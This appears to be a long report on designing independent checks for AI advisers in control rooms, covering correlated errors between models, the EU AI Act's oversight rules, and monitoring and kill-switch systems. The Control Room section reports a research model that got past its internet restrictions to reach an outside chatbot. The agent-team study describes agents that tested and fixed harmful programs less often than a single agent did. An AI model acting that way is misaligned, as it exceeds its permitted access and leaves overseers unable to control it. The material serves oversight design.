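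The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but excluding the questions that Spiro flagged for this reason only changed the average to 0.78. Together, n models whose errors have an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. For three models at 0.77, that is 1.2. Spiro puts it at about 1.3, and either way the second and third models add little information.

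Some of this correlation does not come from shared training. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% make the same error on every question, so their errors correlate perfectly. Sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction when an event is hard to predict. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be comparable.

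### Newer models

Several 2026 studies repeated these measurements on newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each matched the labels on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

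Models from different companies were no more independent than models from the same one. Across six leading models used as judges, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. The errors of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, correlated with the leading models' errors at only 0.07, but the smaller models were right on just 66% of the pairs.

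To apply the earlier formula to these figures, suppose a leading model makes 10,000 such judgements and gets 800 wrong, and a checker objects whenever it would have chosen differently.

| Checker | Errors caught, out of 800 | False objections |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, φ = 0.56 | about 320 | about 320 |
| An open-weight model, φ = 0.07 | about 440 | about 3,040 |
| An equally accurate, fully independent model | about 740 | about 740 |

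The open-weight checker is much less accurate but catches more of the errors. But it raises about seven false objections for each error it catches, and the supervisor in the grid emergency doesn't have time to deal with them. The other leading model is right 92% of the time and raises few false objections, but it catches only two errors in five.

Mistakes in the labels could exaggerate the correlation of 0.56. If a label is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had only a small effect on the result for the open-weight models, but those models are wrong on a third of the pairs. The leading models are wrong on only 8%, so even a few bad labels could account for many of the errors they share.

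Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found slightly higher error correlations within families than across them, 0.53 against 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on harder ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimation questions and found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Errors correlated at 0.59 between answers from different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model, so asking the adviser's own model a second time is a weaker check than asking a different model, even one from the same family.

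Chen also showed that the correlation between pairs of models understates how often a whole group fails together. In one test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate expected from the pairwise correlations. No vote or other way of choosing among the 67 answers could have solved those problems. Because the count is small, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

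However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from the standard on 62 tasks and found that the deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12). The weaker models' deviations correlated at 0.90 on average. A control room may therefore find two strong and fairly independent models, but it would have to test for this.

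### Two signatures, one source

A human second analyst can have the same weakness without anyone noticing. Suppose the analyst in the grid emergency follows the rule of judging before seeing the adviser's recommendation, but saves time by asking a general AI assistant to summarise the alarms and suggest a remedy. If the assistant uses the same model as the adviser, the analyst may record the adviser's answer without having seen it. The supervisor then receives a recommendation and an apparently independent human agreement that both come from the same model.

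In the earlier calculation, an independent analyst stopped 42 wrong recommendations that the operator had missed. If the analyst instead accepts a related model's output half the time, and that model makes the same mistakes as the adviser, the number falls to 21.

An employer could easily mistake this for an improvement, because overall accuracy rises. Working alone, the independent analyst misjudges 550 of the 10,000 recommendations, missing 60 of the AI's 200 errors and wrongly objecting to 490 correct recommendations. The analyst who follows the model half of the time misjudges only 375, because the model is usually right, but catches half as many of the AI's errors. The employer would see the problem only by scoring the analyst separately on cases where the adviser was wrong.

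It is uncertain how often people absorb a model's errors in practice. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, the human forecasts shifted towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the truth. Once Spiro accounted for the shift towards the truth, the models' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant.

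The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it does not show that people resist the models' influence. The forecasters were experienced and much more accurate than the models, and they could not have consulted the models, which came out well after the period in question. An analyst with three minutes to decide and a capable assistant on the next screen has more reason to copy it than those forecasters had.

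Spiro's third comparison suggests that even a person who never uses AI may share its errors. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from human writing. If so, consulting a model would confirm errors people already make and remove a chance to correct them. The comparison covers only five subject areas, and the pattern disappeared in the 60 later questions, so this is only a plausible hypothesis.

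Hiding the adviser's output is therefore not enough to keep the first assessment independent. The analyst also needs a workstation without AI assistance until the software has recorded the judgement. That rules out assistants built into other tools, such as a program that summarises the maintenance log. If the control room allows such tools, it should record which ones the analyst used and which base model each runs on.

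### Separately written programs, 1986 and 2026

Software engineers encountered the same problem when they compared programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

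Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight failed together on two cases. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

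Knight and Leveson suggested that the versions shared failures because some parts of a problem are inherently harder, or because testing removes individual mistakes and leaves shared ones. They did not blame the specification, which earlier users had already corrected. They cautioned that their result applied to one small program and that voting among versions might still be worthwhile.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The researchers could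 calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

The researchers then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence for the method. But more than half of the failures came from one bad program that the other two could usually outvote. Voting did not correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases, almost as many as the 429 on which programs had failed together.

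In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), voting among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Varying the model helped much more than varying the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

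A vote among AI checkers mainly protects a control room against errors specific to one model and does little against errors that most models make.

### What the nuclear regulator asks for

Nuclear plants faced this problem when they replaced analogue protection systems with software. When several components of an analogue system failed together, the cause was usually a slow process such as corrosion, which inspectors could find in time. A software fault can be present in every copy from the first day. In 1993 the NRC therefore approved a rule for digital safety systems. If a shared failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a different means of performing either that function or another function that protects the plant. It must also document why the same failure is unlikely to affect the second means.

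A report for the NRC, Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), distinguishes six kinds of diversity. Each has a counterpart in the grid emergency:

| Kind | What differs | Example in the grid emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design the system | Another developer builds the checker |
| Design | The technical approach | A simulation checks a neural network |
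| Software | The program | Another team writes the simulator |
| Functional | The physical action that gives protection | The power station cuts its output if switching is unsafe |
| Signal | The measurements | The checker reads the crew's log instead of the database |
| Equipment | The hardware | The checker runs on a separate computer |

Regulators have disagreed on how different components must be to count as diverse. According to the National Academies, a draft Canadian guide warned that components with similar software may not be truly diverse, and also recommended different functions and independent sensors. The NRC accepted systems from different vendors that performed the same function. The experiments with programs and language models support the Canadian caution, because systems from different vendors often make the same mistakes. The NRC still treats shared software defects as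 a separate concern, and last revised its guidance on them, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), in May 2024.

The rule does not require plants to measure a correlation, and for very reliable systems they could not. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare. A control room has a milder version of this problem. It needs around 100 of the adviser's errors to estimate what share of them a checker misses to within about ten percentage points. If the adviser is wrong 2% of the time, collecting that many takes 5,000 recommendations. The control room could plant errors instead, but these may not resemble real ones. Plants therefore have to rely heavily on an argument for why two checkers should differ.

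### Which checker is different enough

Using a checker from another developer is better than using the same model twice, but measurements suggest that leading models from different companies still share many errors.

A checker that reads the maintenance crew's log could find the wrong breaker position even if it used the same model as the adviser, so a separate source of facts is the easiest improvement for errors in the data. It does not help if both models reason wrongly from correct facts. Asking the same models to work in a different way has only a modest effect. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated tasks into two deliberately different formal languages. The share of wrong pairs that were wrong in the same way fell from 25% to 22% on one set of tasks and from 10% to 6% on another.

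A physics-based simulator that calculates the current in each power line is not trained on internet text, so it cannot share a language model's misconceptions. But it calculates only the scenario it is given. If an AI checker sets up the simulation, the checker can repeat the adviser's error by choosing the same wrong starting point.

A human without AI can telephone the maintenance crew, notice that a record looks odd and ask whether the question is wrong. People and models share some errors, but the correlation of about 0.3 in the study of synthetic images is lower than most figures for two leading models. That comparison is rough because the tasks differ. People are slower than the other checkers.

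In the grid emergency, a model from another developer can run alongside the analyst's log check and simulation and report anything unusual, but the analyst should give little weight to its agreement. The log and the simulator would still be useful if a model tried to evade review, because neither depends on the model.

### Teams of AI agents check less than one

A company might instead build the adviser and the checker as a team of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether such a team is as careful as one agent working alone. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model.

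In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to find at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part.

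With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs found a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How well a model performs alone, or in a different team task, therefore does not predict how careful it will be in a team.

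Agents in teams kept to their own parts, much as the nurses who checked in pairs sometimes relied on each other. The teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, discovered less often that it would harm patients, and tried less often to fix the problem when they did discover it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but in the news task they clearly explained the difference for only one model.

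Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document with the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and with the power to change any part of it. The safety lead made the agents test more, while the document made them more cautious but did not increase testing.

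A Claude model read the agents' transcripts and classified their behaviour, so the explanation for the gap relies partly on a model from the same family. The researchers calculated the gap itself from the patients the programs missed, so it does not depend on that model. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the target. Finding more sepsis cases meant treating more patients who did not have sepsis, and a control room would similarly get more false objections. The agents did not have to decide within a few minutes, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

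Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a team of agents checks itself. If one agent reads the database, another proposes the switching and a third reviews the proposal, each may do its part correctly while none checks whether the breaker is actually closed. The control room would have to make one checker responsible for that question, with the authority to stop the switching. A human analyst can fill that role and, unlike another agent built on the same model, does not share the team's training.

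## Current law and current practice with AI in operations

The European Union's AI Act, which covers most industries, requires a second person to check an AI system's output only when the system identifies people at a distance. For other high-risk uses, suppliers must make human oversight possible, and the companies using the systems largely decide how many people do it and when. The AI assistants that US nuclear plants have adopted, and one that researchers have proposed for a detector at the physics laboratory CERN, rely on one person to read the output and decide what to do with it.

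### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page (text as of 27 July 2026). The supplier can build the necessary oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that will use it, or do both.

The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state. The supplier has to enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system makes recommendations for people to act on.

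Knowing about the risk of over-reliance only partly protects operators, as the flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues showed. An AI adviser for a power grid could have a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and an override button, and the supervisor could still order the wrong switching because the evidence against it is in the maintenance crew's log. The log belongs to the grid company, so the supplier can only specify that someone should consult it.

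### Why the two-person rule covers so little

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the exemption can cover some of the users whose mistakes would do the most harm.

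The reason for the rule, given in a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified. The same passage allows the two people to come from one organisation and to include the person operating the system, so an operator and one colleague are enough. The word "separately" presumably prevents one person from signing for both, but both already know the match they are checking, so each does a primed check. Article 14(5) also covers only matches the system reports, so nobody has to look again if the system fails to recognise someone.

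A two-person rule suits a match because each person can compare two images and answer yes or no, and waiting for the second answer often does little harm. The overloaded line allows less time for a second answer. Suppose the operator and the analyst each object, independently, to 5% of the 9,800 correct recommendations in the earlier calculation. If the supervisor needed both to confirm, either person's mistake would block a remedy the grid needed, and about 960 correct recommendations would be held up, compared with 490 if only the analyst's confirmation were needed.

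### When the rules apply, and to which systems

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review confirms that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

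Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A privately owned grid company could therefore install an adviser in 2027 and run it for years without any Article 14 duties. The exemption may not last long, since an update to the AI model could count as a significant change.

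Whether a grid adviser is high-risk depends on whether it counts as a safety component. The 2026 regulation narrowed this term to components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes systems used solely for user assistance or performance optimisation unrelated to safety. A supplier might market its adviser as a tool for using the grid more efficiently and argue that a wrong recommendation endangers nobody because a person makes the decision. If regulators accepted this argument, the presence of a human decision-maker would exempt the system from the rules meant to make human oversight work. They have grounds to reject it, because under the regulation a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever else it does.

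The Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under EU aviation law, so Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in aircraft and other products that this law covers.

Organisations already have a duty concerning AI literacy, meaning staff's knowledge of the AI they work with. The 2026 regulation weakened this duty, so they must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. In 1980, by contrast, the NRC required the shift technical advisor to have a degree or equivalent and special training.

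### Conditions for oversight that works

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, explains why adding a person to an automated process often fails to prevent harm. It is guidance, not a legal interpretation. Many of its examples concern decisions about individuals, such as welfare benefits, but several of the assumptions it criticises also matter in a control room.

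An automated system may not hand over to people when it meets an unusual situation. Systems often cannot judge the limits of their own abilities, and even one that detects high uncertainty may have no way to pass the decision on. The EDPS recommends confidence scores and clear reasons for each output. Those would help when an adviser is unsure, but not with the out-of-date breaker record.

Staff who are allowed to override a system may not feel able to do so, because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right or think themselves unqualified to disagree. The EDPS describes how the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm. An analyst whose objections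 never change a decision would be in a similar position.

The EDPS also warns against assuming that people and machines will naturally make up for each other's weaknesses. Boeing expected software on the 737 MAX to handle routine adjustments while pilots dealt with everything else. The pilots had too little information and training to override the software in an emergency, which contributed to two fatal crashes. Each aircraft had two pilots, but a second person helps little if neither has learned how the automation fails.

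The paper's most useful proposal for control rooms is to presume that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. A grid company that followed this proposal would assess its AI adviser as if it opened the breakers itself. The company would then have to show that someone could catch a wrong recommendation in time, because the supervisor's authority to refuse would not be enough.

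### Human judgement over weapons

US military policy is looser. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define an appropriate level, and it does not require a second person or a human decision for every shot.

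US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires most checks before a weapon is used. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this approval some human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attacks that leave little time to react. Patriot batteries in automatic mode did a similar job in 2003, when one shot down a British Tornado. An early design review could have found the overly broad classification criteria that contributed to the loss, but it could not have identified the aircraft for the crew during the engagement.

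### Nuclear plants use AI for documents

US nuclear plants use AI mainly to search records and prepare paperwork. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, states that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to bring AI into their operations in 2026 and that most took it.

One of the main products is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which Atomic Canyon developed with three industry organisations. Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that it was available across the North American fleet after a six-month pilot. Staff can ask questions in plain language and get answers that cite the source records, and they can search reports of past events at other plants by meaning instead of by keyword. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes the purpose as helping workers do more, not replacing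 them. According to IT之家, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about running a plant even in the long term, because of regulation and risk.

An AI search assistant such as NIVA can affect diagnosis even if it has no access to the controls, because its results can shape what a crew believes. If the operators at Three Mile Island had asked such an assistant about a high water level with low pressure, a report on the earlier Davis-Besse event would have pointed them to the stuck relief valve, but a report on a minor valve leak could have strengthened their wrong explanation. The assistant's citations let a second analyst check its answer, provided that the analyst opens the cited record and also looks for events the assistant did not return. If the supervisor and the shift technical advisor both ask NIVA the same question, their agreement is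 weaker evidence than it appears.

Suppliers are also moving from tools that search records towards tools that give advice. Atomic Canyon planned a pilot before the end of 2026 for a function that guides users through technical problems. Nuclearn (2026), whose AI products many US plants already use, announced that it would build decision support for operators using data from GSE Solutions' training simulators. A system that recommends a diagnosis or an action is an AI adviser, even if it is not connected to the plant's controls.

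Simulator data could make the adviser more accurate, but an adviser developed from a simulator and a crew trained on it could share its errors. If the simulator represents a pump incorrectly, for example, both may expect the wrong behaviour. The second analyst would then need evidence from the real plant, such as test records or instrument readings, because checking the advice in the same simulator would repeat the error.

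### A detector assistant that starts without commands

CERN's ALICE experiment studies collisions of heavy ions, and it cannot record physics data without a detector called FIT. Shift staff watch the detector around the clock and often have to diagnose faults under time pressure, using information from several tools. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for an AI adviser to help them.

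In the pilot, the assistant would read measurements, alarm histories and approved documents but could not send any command. Experts would set how long each document is valid and mark outdated procedures as obsolete. The operator would see the version and date of every passage behind an answer. These safeguards address one version of the breaker problem, in which an adviser gives sound advice from an old procedure. They do not reveal errors in a procedure that is still in force.

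Later, the assistant could propose commands from a restricted set, each covering a procedure that experts had approved in advance, such as resetting certain circuit boards. Every command would then go through the following steps:

1. The software shows the command only to staff whose role permits it.
2. The assistant gives its reasons and a preview of the exact operations.
3. The operator confirms or refuses.
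4. A separate program checks the state of the equipment and blocks the command if a safety condition is not met.

The automatic check follows fixed rules, so it cannot make the same reasoning errors as a language model. It can still rely on the same incorrect data as the model. In the grid example, a check that read the breaker database would allow the switching.

Mermer and colleagues plan to measure the assistant's accuracy by having operators mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. An operator who accepts a wrong suggestion would probably mark it as correct, so this measure would miss the errors that matter most. Experts could later review a sample of the suggestions without seeing the operator's rating. Mermer and colleagues also hope that the number of manual interventions per shift will fall. Fewer interventions would reduce operators' workload, but also their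 practice. The plan compares diagnosis times with and without the assistant, and the unaided cases could also give operators regular practice.

### Layers of oversight in air traffic control

Article 14 and the CERN design both focus on the moment when someone sees an output. Gaube and colleagues describe real-time oversight, in which people correct or stop individual outputs, and add two slower layers. In systemic oversight, developers or analysts look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. They apply the framework to air traffic control, with its controllers, planners and supervisors, among other settings.

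An AI could recommend when to split a busy sector of airspace in two, with the supervisor deciding whether to open another desk. The planner, who already has the separate task of looking ahead, could act as a second analyst, but usually works from the same traffic data as the AI and the controller. A specialist who compared a month of recommendations with the traffic that followed could find a pattern that nobody on shift could see, such as the AI always recommending a split too late on stormy days.

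The Überlingen collision shows why the slower layers matter for emergencies. No one in the centre could make up for the missing planner in the five minutes available, but months earlier a compliance officer could have ended the practice of leaving one controller alone. Similarly, an analyst may have no time during a storm to question a faulty breaker record, but someone could measure every month how often the database disagrees with the maintenance log.

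### Approvals that people wave through

If an AI system is the operator, a person can approve each action before it happens, but approval can become a formality if there are too many requests. Suppose an AI asks for approval 100 times in an eight-hour shift and two of the requests are wrong. Checking all 100 properly, at three minutes each, would take five hours, and the supervisor has other work. If the supervisor examines one request in five, chosen at random, catches 70% of the errors in those and approves the rest on sight, they have a 14% chance of stopping any given error. The log would still show a human approval for nearly every action, much as hospital records show two signatures for a check even when one nurse told the other what to expect.

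The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but a system largely determines. One remedy is to require approval for fewer actions. If only ten of the 100 actions could overload a line, checking those ten takes half an hour. The AI could do the other 90 within fixed limits, as in the CERN proposal's set of approved procedures, and an analyst could review a sample afterwards. The company would need good evidence that those 90 are harmless, because nobody would check them before they took effect.

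### Stopping an AI within 35 seconds

People can let the AI work and stop it if something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. OpenAI described a system of this kind, Control Room, in November 2026. It covers the company's research computing, where models run experiments and use software tools.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how the switch works. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model first checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the job receives no more output, though its own code may continue to run. Stopping can take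 up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests.

The stop works even if the model or the researcher's code does not comply with it. If Control Room itself fails, requests to the models are blocked until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. This rule already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

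NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room removes the mechanical fault, but the reviewer must still judge whether the behaviour justifies a stop and must know that the decision is theirs.

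The time before a stop order can also be much longer than 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the clock starts only when the order arrives. OpenAI aims for its monitoring to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that window. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and someone ordered a stop immediately, the 35 seconds would be about 2% of the total time.

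That pace may suit research, but the overloaded line in the grid example disconnects after ten minutes. If an AI operator were due to open the breaker at 14:08, the stop order would have to reach a system like Control Room by 14:07:25. Someone would have to find the fault before then, which is the second analyst's job. A monitoring model could do part of that job, and OpenAI's monitor detected the September incident. But a monitor that looks for unauthorised access or destructive behaviour would be unlikely to flag an AI that follows its instructions and relies on an old breaker record.

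Stopping is also safer in research than in a control room. Stopping an experiment loses computing time, but staff can restart it the next day. When an AI operator stops during a grid emergency, the line keeps heating, and someone has to find and carry out another remedy. Article 14 requires a stop that leaves the AI system in a safe state, but the grid can still be in danger. An analyst who has followed the emergency from the start can tell the supervisor what to do next, such as ordering the power station to cut its output before 14:04.

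CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of its stops were false alarms. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how well the monitoring separates dangerous behaviour from ordinary work. An operations control room that installed a stop button would need the same two counts.

### Who checks, and with what

The arrangements differ in what the checker sees and how long the check can take:

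| Arrangement | Who checks | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule for biometric identification | Two people, one of whom may operate the system | The reported match; the rule names no other source | No limit, but no action until both confirm | Either can block action |
| Nuclear document assistant | The employee who asked | Cited records | Depends on the task | The employee decides |
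| CERN proposal, later stage | The operator, then an automatic check | Reasons, preview of the command, equipment status | Before each command | Either can block the command |
| Control Room and monitoring | A monitoring model and staff | The model's actions and available reasoning | Alert within 30 minutes (target), stop within 35 seconds of the order | Either can stop the job |

None of these arrangements requires a person to record a judgement before seeing the AI's output, or to consult a source that the AI did not use. Article 14 would allow the supplier of a grid adviser to ask for both, because suppliers can specify measures for the organisation that uses the system.
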